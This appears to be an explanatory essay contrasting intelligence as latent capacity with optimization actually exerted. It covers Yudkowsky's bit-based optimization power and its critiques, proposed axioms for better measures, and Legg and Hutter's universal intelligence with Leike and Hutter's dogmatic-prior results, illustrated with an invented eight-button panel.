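# Intelligence as latent capacity versus optimization actually exerted

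## What a system could do and what it does

Writers on intelligence use the word for both what a system is able to bring about and what it actually brings about. The two usually go together, but they differ for a chess program that is loaded in a computer's memory and has not been asked to play. The program could beat any human player, though it has made no moves today. It may be exactly as intelligent now as it will be in the middle of a game, since the code is the same. Or intelligence may lie in results, in which case the program has produced nothing yet to assess.

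Two terms distinguish these answers. *Latent capacity*, or capability, is what a system can bring about, whether or not it ever does. *Optimization exerted* is how far a system has actually moved the world towards outcomes that rank higher in some *preference ordering*, a ranking of outcomes from best to worst. In chess, a win ranks above a draw, and a draw above a loss. The waiting program has an enormous capacity to win games but has exerted no optimization on any of them.

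The *bit*, a common unit for optimization exerted, measures how improbable a result was. A result with one chance in two is one bit, and each halving of the chance adds another, so one chance in 1,024 is ten bits and one in a million is about twenty. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a switch that decides whether the world survives, when nobody knows which position it is in. If both positions are equally likely, forcing the switch into the good one is one bit of optimization, regardless of the stakes.

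The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, explain them with a guessing game. In each round, two 50-cent coins are tossed and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The *environment* is whatever receives a system's actions and returns observations and rewards, here the apparatus that tosses the coins, shows how they fell and pays out. The *reward* is the number it returns, here one dollar or nothing. A *policy* is a rule that gives the system's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for every history it might meet. "Always guess one" is a policy, and with fair coins it is the best one because it wins half the rounds, while "always guess two" wins a quarter. A subtler policy is to count the heads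 and change the guess if the coins look biased.

A policy covers situations that never arise, so it contains more than any record of past play. The counting player's policy specifies a guess after a run of fifty double heads, even if the coins never produce one. But a policy can still fail to show what a player is capable of, since a brilliant statistician might follow "always guess two" out of boredom.

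### Dispositions and their manifestations

Philosophers call a property like the chess program's skill a *disposition*. A disposition concerns what a thing would do in certain conditions, and its *manifestation* is the thing actually doing it. Fragility is a disposition and breaking is its manifestation, so a wine glass can be fragile for a century without ever breaking. *Dispositions and Occurrences* (Alston, 1971) traces the prominence of this contrast in the philosophy of mind to Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind*. Ryle argued that much of what we call mental consists of dispositions rather than private inner episodes, so a mathematician can be called clever even while asleep.

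People tend to say what a thing can do without stating the conditions. The political scientist Keith Dowding, in *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008), points out that we judge ordinary objects fragile at the temperatures at which we handle them, whereas a scientist would define fragility relative to temperature. The chess program's ability to win likewise depends on electricity, a playable position and some seconds per move. It also depends on the program's code and the machine that runs it, just as the glass breaks easily because of the way its atoms bond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether every disposition has an underlying basis of this kind.

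A fragile glass breaks when struck hard enough, but people can choose not to use many of their powers even when every outward condition is in place. The political theorist Steven Lukes, in the second edition of *Power* (2005), takes this point about "two-way" powers from Aristotle and the philosopher Anthony Kenny. Not all human powers are two-way, since someone who knows French cannot help understanding a French remark. Vetter, in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, observes that refraining even presupposes the ability, because one cannot refrain from what one could not have done. Inaction is therefore weak evidence of incapacity. While a glass that survives a hammer blow was probably not fragile, a guest who never says a word of Greek may speak it perfectly.

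Aristotle's *On the Soul* distinguishes three senses in which we can call someone a knower, using grammar as the example. Any human being is a knower in a weak sense, because humans are the kind of creature that can learn grammar. A person who has studied it is a knower in a stronger sense, able to use the knowledge at will if nothing outside prevents it. A person who is now recognizing a letter as an A is a knower in the fullest sense. Aristotle adds elsewhere in the work that someone who has learned but is not using the knowledge is still only potentially knowing, though not in the same way as before learning. A computer with no software, a loaded chess program and a chess program in mid-game roughly correspond to these three stages.

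In everyday speech, the word "can" covers all of these grades of capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who can understand French, which may mean that he already knows it, that he could learn it by taking classes, or that he is now sober enough to follow it. The second sense is the hardest to handle when measuring capacity, because it is hard to say how much help is too much. Legg and Hutter remark that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would remain a formidable player, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless without a good deal of human intervention. Deep Blue could play the altered game if enough programmers worked on it, but the same is true of almost any computer.

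Psychologists have also disagreed about this distinction. Herbert Woodrow defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", so a child who learns quickly may count as more intelligent than a knowledgeable adult. Legg and Hutter attribute such disagreements to how much time a system is given to solve a problem. A system that solves a hard problem immediately may only be drawing on experience, while trying every possibility may be enough if there is a very long time. They judge intelligence by how quickly a system learns and adapts within the limits the problem sets.

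### Two fallacies about power

Political scientists met this problem when they tried to find out who holds power in a city. Lukes (2012) recounts how Robert Dahl and his colleagues, in work published in 1961, tested whether a hidden elite ruled New Haven. They checked whether the supposed elite's preferences regularly prevailed, and concluded that there was no such elite because different groups won on different issues. Their method recorded only which groups won, so it could not identify a group that could have won but did not try.

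The political philosopher Peter Morriss named two mistakes about abilities. The *exercise fallacy* equates an ability with its use, and the *vehicle fallacy* equates it with the thing that underlies it. Kenny, whom Lukes quotes, found the exercise fallacy in Hume, who called the distinction between a power and its exercise frivolous. He found the vehicle fallacy in Descartes, who tried to identify the powers of bodies with their geometrical properties. Lukes charges Dahl's school with the exercise fallacy because it equated being powerful with winning, and he admits that his own earlier essay also looked only at power in use. His example of the vehicle fallacy is measuring power by counting weapons and troops. The United States had military superiority in Vietnam and in postwar Iraq, but found that this was not the same as having power.

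Someone who commits the exercise fallacy would say the chess program has no strength until a game starts, and someone who commits the vehicle fallacy would judge its strength by the speed of the processor. Still, Lukes allows that seeing power used is evidence that someone has it, and that counting resources gives a clue to who does.

Dowding denies that the vehicle fallacy is a fallacy if resources are measured relative to other people's, since what a sum of money can do depends on how much everyone else has. This is a fair correction to crude counting, but it expands the "vehicle" to include rivals and their strategies as well as the agent's own means. For the chess program, the vehicle would include the code, the computer, the clock and the opponent, and a description of all these would contain nearly everything needed to predict the game.

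An older suspicion is that capacities explain nothing. Molière's doctor says that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive power", and the sociologist Bruno Latour proposed giving up the notion of power for a similar reason, that it only names what still has to be explained. Lukes, following Morriss, answers by pointing to how people use the notion. Brian Barry observed that the powerful people in any society must include those whom the CIA would want to bribe. Someone choosing whom to bribe needs to know in advance what each official could do if persuaded. A capacity can therefore be worth knowing about even when it is a poor explanation of what happened.

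### Ability and achievement in the definitions of intelligence

The ambiguity was present when AI theorists first tried to define "intelligence" precisely. In one post, Yudkowsky took the outcome a system had achieved and asked what share of all possible outcomes ranked at least as high. He expressed that improbability in bits and called it *optimization power*, which measures a result that has already occurred. But the post opens by saying that if he thinks you are a powerful intelligence and knows something of what you want, he will predict that you steer events towards it. It closes by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", where "optimization" could mean the activity or a talent for it. When a reader asked how this differed from wealth and power, Yudkowsky replied that he did not directly equate intelligence with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain. The next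 day's post, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, divided optimization power by the resources needed, or by the optimization that had already gone into building the system.

Later expositions treated intelligence as a latent capacity. The LessWrong Wiki restated the definition as a measure of an agent's "capacity" for efficient cross-domain optimization. *Playing Taboo with Intelligence*, an introductory essay of 2011, went further and used "optimization power", which had earlier meant the improbability of a result, to mean an agent's ability to optimize for its goals in a wide range of environments. The essay divides this ability by resources because a gift of ten billion dollars from Bill Gates would greatly increase anyone's ability to achieve goals without changing their intelligence.

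Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as a disposition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Among the definitions from AI researchers that Yudkowsky quoted in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), one by Ray Kurzweil also uses the word "ability", and one by Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum uses "power". But Legg and Hutter set aside the case of an agent with no desire to use its intelligence, arguing that such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. They were interested in the concrete kind, which appears when an agent actively pursues an objective. Their formal measure, *universal intelligence*, therefore adds up the reward that a policy can expect to earn across environments, giving simpler environments more weight. It scores what a system would do, which may not be the best it could do.

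### The eight-button world

The measures can be compared using a small invented example. A panel has eight buttons, each leading to a different outcome, worth from 8 for the best down to 1 for the worst. The buttons are unlabeled, so finding the best one takes some work, such as tracing the wires. If nobody presses a button, one of the eight outcomes happens at random, each with the same chance. These chances are the *default distribution*, the probabilities of the outcomes if the system does not act. The values determine the preference ordering and also serve as rewards.

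Four systems face this panel. The *worker* traces the wires, finds the button for 8 and presses it. The *idler* can search and press just as well, but never presses a button unless asked. The *adviser* can name the best button but has no way to press it. The *jammed button* does no searching. The button for 8 happens to be stuck down, so the best outcome occurs every time.

| System | Can find the best button | Can press a button | Outcome if nobody else steps in |
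|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| Idler | Yes | Yes | Random |
| Adviser | Yes | No | Random |
| Jammed button | No | No, it is already down | 8 |

Someone who saw only the outcomes would group the worker with the jammed button, and the idler with the adviser, while someone who examined only search ability would rate the worker, the idler and the adviser as equals and the button as faulty hardware. Yudkowsky remarked that if a coin always comes up heads, there is no need to suppose that it wants to, and the same applies to the button. The worker and the idler have the same capacity but different policies, so calling the idler incapable would be the exercise fallacy. It is easy to commit the vehicle fallacy with the adviser, because its search software may be identical to the idler's even though it cannot change anything alone. With a willing person at the panel, the adviser's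 knowledge is enough to get the 8.

Theorists have proposed four ways to score a system: by the outcome it achieves, by its success across many environments, by what it would do if it tried, and by how fully it uses what it has. These approaches differ on how to score systems that are idle, myopic (choosing only by near-term consequences) or non-agentic (predicting, answering or computing without pursuing outcomes in the world). They also leave open whether anyone can detect unused capacity and whether capability is a good proxy for danger.

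## Measuring optimization by the outcome achieved

Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power depends only on the result achieved, and the score is higher when chance was less likely to produce a result at least as good. Yudkowsky (2008) introduced the idea with a car in *Optimization*, six weeks before *Measuring Optimization Power*. A Toyota Corolla consists of roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost all arrangements of those atoms would not be vehicles, and most of the drivable ones would be worse than a Corolla, perhaps because the air conditioner did not work. The Corolla is not the best car its atoms could make, but it scores highly because only a minute fraction of the arrangements are as good or better.

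### From a count to a probability

The score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached, counting that one. In the eight-button world, the worker reaches the 8, the best of the eight outcomes, and scores −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. The second-best outcome would have scored 2 bits, because two outcomes in eight are at least as good, and the outcome worth 4 would have scored 0.68 bits. The worst outcome scores 0 bits, since every outcome is at least as good.

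Counting works here because the eight outcomes are equally likely when nobody presses a button. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an essay of 2023, covers the general case with a default distribution. The optimization power of an outcome x is then:

OP(x) = −log₂ (default probability of an outcome at least as good as x)

If a loose wire made the 8 happen half the time by default, reaching it would score only 1 bit. This version also works for problems with infinitely many outcomes, where counting them is impossible.

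Scores for independent tasks add up. A system that hits a target covering one quarter of the possible outcomes in one task and one eighth in another has hit a combined target covering one thirty-second, so its total is 2 + 3 = 5 bits. A chess program's total therefore grows with every game it wins, even if its play never improves.

When an action can lead to several outcomes, its score is the average of their optimization powers, weighted by the chance that the action leads to each. If the worker could not tell the two best buttons apart and picked one of them at random, the action would score ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5 bits. Pressing any of the eight at random would score about 1.09 bits. This is more than zero because the worst outcome scores zero and all the others score more.

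Theorists still start from a default distribution, though some now use "power" to mean an optimizer's setting rather than a score for the outcome it achieves. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines an optimizer as a rule that shifts probability towards better outcomes as its optimizing power increases. One such rule, the Boltzmann optimizer, leaves the initial probabilities unchanged at power 0. In an example with four outcomes, it makes the best two more likely than they were initially at power 1, and only the best one more likely at power 10. But the definition also allows an optimizer that selects a best outcome at any power above zero, so optimizers with the same power can achieve very different outcomes.

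### Why score results

Scoring an outcome requires only the result, a ranking of possible results and a default distribution over them. It requires no assumptions about what a system would do if it tried, or whether it can try at all, so the measure applies to natural selection as readily as to a chess player. Yudkowsky preferred to speak of optimization *processes* because many feats are not the work of a single agent. Building a nuclear power plant, he noted, takes an economy and a history of science as well as several crews of workers.

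Results also matter because they are what affects other people. Yudkowsky argued that if a machine wiped out humanity, it would make no difference that someone had called it mechanical and "not really intelligent".

A high score is also evidence that an optimizer is at work, since a ten-bit result would be surprising without one. But any result can look optimized to someone who picks the preferences afterwards. Any particular sequence of thirty coin tosses has about one chance in a billion of occurring, and a mind might have wanted exactly the sequence that came up. To guard against this, Yudkowsky requires a guess about what a mind wants and how powerful it is to shorten the description of events by more than the length of the guess itself. "Deep Blue will steer towards a win" passes this test because it is short and correctly predicts how the game will end, even for someone who cannot predict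 a single move.

A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* also pointed out that if we know any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a ten-bit result is evidence against an optimizer. The reader compared inferring an optimizer from the score alone to a common misuse of p-values, which also give the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A proper inference compares how probable the actual result is with an optimizer and without one, and a score in bits only bears on how probable it is without one.

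### Small targets and hard problems

Shane Legg objected to Yudkowsky that a tiny target can still be easy to hit. He argued that an enormous space is trivial to search if it slopes smoothly towards the best point, while a bigger target in a smaller space may be practically impossible to find. In a June 2012 critique, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong gave the example of an agent that has to print a whole number and prefers smaller ones. It will print 0, which counts as about 33 bits of optimization if the printer can print ten digits and about 66 if it can print twenty.

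Solutions to problems of very different difficulty can also earn equal scores. A reader of Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) compared subtraction with finding values that make a long logical formula true, which is a central problem in computer science and far harder. Both problems can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either one. A pocket calculator that does the subtraction would then earn as many bits as a program that solves the logic problem.

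In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader imagined two buttons that are equally easy to press. One brings about the best possible world and the other delivers a taco, so their scores differ vastly. Similarly, on the eight-button panel, someone who has already traced the wires can score 3 bits or 0.68 bits with the same effort.

An AI can also do a great deal of work and score almost nothing. Another of Yudkowsky's readers described an AI whose only goal is to keep a particular coin from landing heads on its next toss. It vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around a star, to power an endless search for signs that it was tricked and the coin still exists. The coin had an even chance of not landing heads anyway, so the AI scores only about one bit. Its ranking has only two grades, heads and not heads, so nothing else it does to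 the solar system affects its score.

Yudkowsky answered Legg by distinguishing how difficult a problem feels, how much optimization power goes into solving it, and how much intelligence the solver uses. How difficult a problem feels depends on who is judging. People take for granted solutions that are obvious to them, even ones a chimpanzee would never find. Once Deep Blue's programmers had built it, they could win any number of games by pressing a button, but the program still had to steer every game to a win. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient optimization across domains, so a high score in one domain does not establish intelligence.

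The two buttons and the coin therefore don't contradict the measure, which was never meant to track effort. Legg still objected. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had introduced the bits as a way to quantify the power of a mind, and that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could get a massive score on an easy problem. He seems to be right. The printer's 66 bits correctly measure how unlikely a random number was to be as good, but they are not evidence of a powerful mind.

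Another objection was that the measure ignores time and memory, so exhaustive search, which tries every option, would always get the top score. Armstrong replied that the outcome already reflects such limits. An AI that will be destroyed unless it produces something within a year scores zero if it is still searching when the year ends. His critic largely conceded the point. But the reply works only if the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and deadline, rather than to an algorithm in the abstract.

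### The same system in different surroundings

A whole system's score depends on its position as well as its skill. Armstrong remarked that an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant, and that a naive search running across the internet has more than a much better program running on Colossus, the British wartime computer. He accepted this because he wanted to know how powerful a system actually is, not how powerful it could be elsewhere. He was more troubled by the case of two systems that are identical except that one wants to write a brilliant sonnet and the other wants to write it while embodied in the Andromeda galaxy. The second system scores lower because it is less able to get what it wants, yet it is plausibly more dangerous.

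One of Yudkowsky's readers asked about two identical computers buried in the moon, only one of which has enough energy nearby to get itself out. Either the energy is part of the optimization process, in which case the two processes were never identical, or identical processes can have different power. Yudkowsky accepted a similar consequence when another reader raised the case of a man who loses his limbs. He said that the man becomes less powerful, but must be very intelligent if he can still shape the world as he wants.

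An optimization score depends on how the agent ranks outcomes as much as on its surroundings. Someone who is perfectly happy watching television at home has reached the top of their own ranking. Measured against every possible state of the world, this is an astronomically improbable success. A reader who raised this case in response to *Towards Measures of Optimisation* was reluctant to credit anyone with that much optimization power for it. Measuring against a default distribution can solve this particular problem. If the person would have ended up on the sofa nine evenings in ten anyway, an evening there scores only 0.15 bits.

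### Choosing the default

The same reader thought the repair only moved the problem elsewhere. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a default distribution can reflect this by making tacos less likely in deserts. But setting those probabilities requires already knowing what makes a taco easy or hard to get, which is close to what the measure was supposed to reveal.

Abram Demski argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that the difficulty of finding a default depends on the kind of process. A *selection* process, such as a program that tries many designs and keeps the best, works through an explicit set of candidates, so we can compare its final choice with a random candidate fairly objectively. A *control* process, such as a heat-seeking missile, takes only one path. Its other paths are hypothetical, so somebody has to decide whether an unguided missile would have flown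 straight, fallen or wandered.

Armstrong found a deeper version of this problem. The default case leaves out the system, so no world the system produces exactly matches a world in the default distribution. To say that chance could have produced the same outcome, we have to treat worlds with and without the system as equivalent. This is harmless for eight buttons, but it is much less clear what "the same apart from the system" means if the system has changed nearly everything. Constructing the baseline also requires us to ignore the agent's competence while keeping everything else we know. If a friend is driving us to the airport through a city we do not know, for example, the natural baseline is a driver who turns at random. We must therefore have identified the agent already, which makes the measure better suited to checking a suspected optimizer than to finding one.

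Another critic objected that the score seems to depend on ignorance, because someone who understood a system completely would never be surprised by what it did and so would never find any optimization in it. The reply in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* was that the measure is deliberately relative to a prior, which describes what would happen without the optimizer. Learning how the optimizer works therefore doesn't change the prior. Suppose a room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without a cleaning robot. A robot that tidies it scores 11 bits, however well the builder understands the robot. If the builder becomes more certain that the room would have stayed untidy, the score goes up.

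An experimenter can avoid reasoning about hypothetical worlds by setting up the same mess twice and using the robot only once. This works well for rooms and buttons, but less well for events that nobody can repeat. In those cases, two observers with different priors may score the same achievement differently without either being mistaken.

### What a better measure would need

Yudkowsky's measure uses only a ranking of outcomes, so it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Armstrong worried about an AI that finds a solution ten thousand bits rarer than the human one but only slightly better. Some readers replied that there is little to gain in such a problem. If half of all solutions are nearly perfect, one bit is enough to reach them, and a hundred more bits will not help much.

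Gambles are a harder problem for this measure. Suppose an action on the eight-button panel leads to the 8 or the 1 with equal chances. It scores ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5 bits, while an action that leads to the 6 for certain scores only 1.42. Yet the gamble's average value is 4.5, no better than leaving the panel alone. Armstrong showed that the problem is general. If the value of the best outcome rose to ten trillion, an even chance of it would become far better than the second-best outcome for certain, but the scores would stay the same because the ranking of the eight outcomes would not change.

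An obvious remedy is to use *utilities*, numbers that express how much better one outcome is than another. Utilities, like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, have no natural zero or unit, so a good measure should not depend on which scale we choose. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considered measuring utility upwards from the worst outcome and calculating the share of the default total that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. On the panel, the 8 then scores 2 bits. But the score depends on the worst outcome even if that outcome is impossible and so should not matter. Adding an impossible outcome worth minus one million raises the score to almost exactly 3 bits. The essay says such additions push scores towards zero, but under its formula they push scores back towards Yudkowsky's.

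A sequel later in 2023 listed what a good measure ought to satisfy. The measure would compare the default distribution with the distribution that an action brings about, using a utility function. The sequel set six formal requirements:

- Continuity: tiny changes in probabilities or utilities do not make the score jump.
- Invariance under scaling: multiplying all utilities by the same positive number does not change the score.
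- Invariance under translation: adding the same number to all utilities does not change it either.
- Zero for no gain: an action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
- Strict monotonicity: an action with higher expected utility always scores higher.
- Convex-linearity: the score of a gamble between two actions is the weighted average of their scores.

The seventh, informal requirement was that the measure should be interesting and not weird. To be interesting, it should at least do more than restate expected utility. A score that depends on impossible outcomes, for example, would be weird.

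The only measures that meet all six formal requirements are shifted and rescaled versions of expected utility. Convex-linearity implies that an action's score is an average of scores for individual outcomes. Monotonicity implies that ranking actions by this average gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern then implies that the outcome scores are the original utilities, possibly shifted and rescaled. The zero requirement fixes the shift, leaving only the choice of unit. One can, for instance, divide the gain in expected utility by the gap in utility between the best and worst outcomes, which gives the worker (8 − 4.5) / 7 = 0.5. One reader suggested counting standard deviations of improvement, which is another choice of unit.

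Such formulas behave well but add little to expected utility, so they are not interesting. The sequel called this moderately strong evidence of impossibility. It is not a strict proof, because "interesting" has no exact definition, and the sequel left open whether a subtler choice of unit might lead to a better measure.

Scott Garrabrant, another theorist of agency, suggested giving up convex-linearity. His proposal starts from *disturbance*, a measure of how far an action moves the probabilities from their defaults, whether for better or worse. An action's score is the smallest disturbance that could have achieved an expected utility at least as high, so wasted motion earns nothing. The sequel measured disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. For actions that make things worse, it subtracted the smallest disturbance that would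 restore the default level. Here is how the proposals score four actions on the panel:

| What the action leads to | Average value | Yudkowsky's bits | Gain divided by range | Garrabrant's bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 for certain | 8 | 3 | 0.5 | Infinite |
| 6 for certain | 6 | 1.42 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 8 or 1, equal chances | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Any of the eight, equal chances | 4.5 | 1.09 | 0 | 0 |

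Yudkowsky's measure violates monotonicity by scoring the gamble above the certain 6, and it violates the zero requirement in the last two rows. It is also discontinuous. If the value of the second-best outcome rose gradually from 7 to 8, the score for reaching the best outcome would stay at 3 bits until the two tied, then drop to 2. Garrabrant's proposal avoids all three problems. The infinite score arises because, in the sequel's formula, the divergence between a certain outcome and a default that leaves other outcomes open is infinite. Swapping the two distributions in the divergence gives a certain 8 a score of 3 bits, as in Yudkowsky's measure.

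Without convex-linearity, an action's score is no longer an average over its outcomes, so an observer who sees only a finished car or a won game cannot work out that result's share of the bits. Yudkowsky's measure can be used to score such results, which was much of its appeal.

Whether Yudkowsky's measure needs fixing depends on what it is for. Alex Altair, who has also tried to formalize optimization, holds that optimization is only a system moving up an ordering, and that utilities belong to agents, which need them to choose between gambles. On that view, a measure of optimization can ignore expected utility without being flawed. One of the sequel's readers doubted the zero and monotonicity requirements for a different reason. The reader argued that a menial job may pay better than a successful armed robbery, but it is hard to see why the job should therefore take more optimization. The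 reply was that perhaps only useful optimization deserves credit, and a difficult robbery that brings in little money is not very impressive.

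## Measuring intelligence by success across many environments

The jammed button produces the best outcome on one panel but would be useless on most others. A single result cannot show this, but Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure accounts for it by counting a policy's expected rewards in every environment that a computer could simulate.

### The formula term by term

The *value* of a policy π in an environment μ, written V(π, μ), is the policy's expected total reward there. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on when the totals are compared. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the explorer trails 36 to 90, but after 1,000 it leads 936 to 900. Researchers usually handle this by discounting future rewards at a fixed rate.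 However, an agent that discounts by 5% a round has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, and some tasks need longer plans. Legg and Hutter instead include only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. Each environment then determines how much speed matters, and every value lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter measure how simple an environment is by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a short loop can print them, whereas a long random string usually has no program much shorter than itself. An environment's weight is 2 to the power −K, so each extra bit in its shortest program halves the weight. The universal intelligence of a policy is then:

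Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum (Σ) runs over all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a program can calculate. Coin tossing qualifies, because a program can calculate the chance of heads even though it can't predict the result of a toss.

Legg and Hutter defend the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58 as the next number. Using uneven weights also avoids an objection based on "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method beats any other on average if every problem counts equally. The weights reflect how complex an environment is, which can differ from how hard it is to do well there. An extremely complex world that gives the maximum reward whatever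 the agent does is easy, but it still gets a tiny weight.

Nobody can work out a real system's exact score, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Hutter presented the formula as a definition rather than a test. They suggested estimating the score by generating random programs, treating each one as an environment and running the agent in it.

### Luck and breadth

A system will never meet most of the environments in the sum, so its score describes how it would perform rather than its track record. This is the best argument for using the measure to assess latent capacity. A chess program deleted before its first game has the same universal intelligence as an identical copy that wins a championship.

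Legg and Hutter use a game to show why a track record can mislead. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note only by saying yes. After twelve rounds, any sensible player has learned to say yes. But in the thirteenth round, the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive by luck.

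The sum includes both an ordinary version of this game and the deadly one. If each note counts as a reward of 0.05, all twenty add up to 1. A player who always says yes earns 1 in the ordinary game and 0.60 in the deadly one, while a player who says no only in the thirteenth round earns 0.95 in both. The lucky "no" therefore lowers the reward by 0.05 in the ordinary game and raises it by 0.35 in the deadly one, so it increases the weighted total only if the deadly game has more than a seventh of the ordinary game's weight. But a program for the deadly game needs extra instructions to single out one round, and three extra bits are enough to cut its weight to an eighth of the ordinary game's, which is below that threshold.

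Breadth also counts for more than excellence at one task. Deep Blue would do extremely well at chess, but chess is a fairly complex environment and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue can do little in any other. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very simple learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. This learner can exploit simple regularities in a vast number of environments, so its universal intelligence is higher than Deep Blue's. A learner that also remembers its last two actions scores higher still, because it can succeed, for example, where the reward comes from alternating between two actions. Legg and Hutter were less sure how people would score, because much of the human brain is specialized for the human senses.

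We can see the effect of breadth by adding seven more panels to the eight-button world, with the same outcomes shifted along by one button on the first, two on the second, and so on. Each button is then the best choice on exactly one panel. We weight the panels equally and, for convenience, keep the values from 1 to 8. The worker traces the wires every time and averages 8. Holding down the same button on every panel produces each outcome once, so the jammed button now averages only 4.5, the same as leaving every panel alone.

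### A policy of not trying

Universal intelligence depends only on a system's policy, not on what else the system could have done. A stubborn idler could be able to trace the wires as well as the worker but ignore all requests and never act in any environment. It would have the same policy as a machine with no search software, and therefore the same score. The measure thus captures a disposition to succeed rather than the ability to succeed.

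The ordinary idler does better because its policy includes what it would do if someone asked. In some environments in the sum, the observations include such a request, and the idler then finds the 8. A system's universal intelligence can therefore reflect a capacity it has never used, as long as some history would lead the system to use it.

Legg and Hutter judge intelligence only by behavior. They describe intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, and do not require any particular set of them. The philosopher Ned Block had objected to behavioral tests because a machine could hold an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter answered that if a table really did well in a huge range of environments, its inner workings would not matter to them. They also reject Yudkowsky's approach of dividing performance by the resources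 used. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

This is a reasonable position for someone who wants to know what a machine will accomplish, but it is less helpful for judging what the machine could accomplish if its behavior changed. A capable machine that does nothing gets the same score as a rock.

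A very low score can also be a sign of great capacity. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high, because inverting the rewards turns a system that minimizes reward into one that maximizes it. A saboteur needs all the worker's skill to trace the wires and press the button for 1, yet it averages only 1 on the eight panels, while the stubborn idler averages 4.5.

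### How the weights can favor doing nothing

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a *reference machine*, an idealized computer that can run any program. Switching to another machine changes K by no more than the length of a program that translates between the two. But each bit added to K halves a weight, and each bit removed doubles it, so a long translator can change the weights greatly. Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine could change the ranking of agents, though they expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

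Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI was the one most likely to avoid this problem. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No policy can score higher than AIXI if the agent and the measure use the same reference machine. No computer can run AIXI, but Leike and Hutter show that a long enough table of its opening moves would score almost as well when later rewards count for little.

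Leike and Hutter's main theorem shows how much depends on the choice of reference machine. For any computable policy, such as never acting, they construct an environment that behaves exactly like the usual weighted mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows that policy. The first time the agent deviates, the environment switches to what they call hell, where the reward is 0 forever. They then define a reference machine that gives this environment almost all the weight and the usual mixture the small remainder. The resulting weights are a *dogmatic prior*.

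Suppose the usual mixture makes up 1% of the prior. An agent with this prior is 99% sure that departing from the policy leads to hell, so it expects at most 1% of the maximum reward if it departs. If it expects more than that from following the policy, it follows it. It then never learns whether departing would really lead to hell, because its observations are the same either way until it departs. A dogmatic prior could, for example, make AIXI stick to a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing at random.

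The theorem affects scores in two ways:

- If AIXI uses a prior that is dogmatic about a terrible policy, it follows that policy. Measured with an ordinary reference machine, it then scores close to the minimum.
- If the measure itself uses the dogmatic prior, departing from the favored policy earns almost nothing. Any computable policy can therefore score close to the maximum that is possible on some machine, and Leike and Hutter note that this includes "do nothing".

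An ordinary AIXI can also score badly when the measure's weights are chosen to penalize it. Leike and Hutter give nearly all the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, while other policies score close to 1.

On the eight panels, a prior that is dogmatic about doing nothing might give 99% of the weight to copies on which pressing any button cuts off all rewards. The worker would then average 0.08 and the stubborn idler 4.5. The idler earns no more than before, and comes out ahead because pressing buttons now earns far less. This ranking is sometimes right, since standing still is intelligent in a minefield, but the formula doesn't determine how much weight minefields should have.

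Predictors largely avoid this problem. A strange reference machine causes them to make only a limited number of extra mistakes, because they see each correct answer whatever they guessed. An agent sees only the consequences of what it does. Researchers have designed agents that explore enough to overcome a bad prior, but these agents must sometimes take actions that they expect to be extremely harmful. Leike and Hutter proved that no policy does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one, since for any two policies there is an environment that rewards the first and punishes the second. We therefore can't use this kind of comparison to avoid choosing weights.

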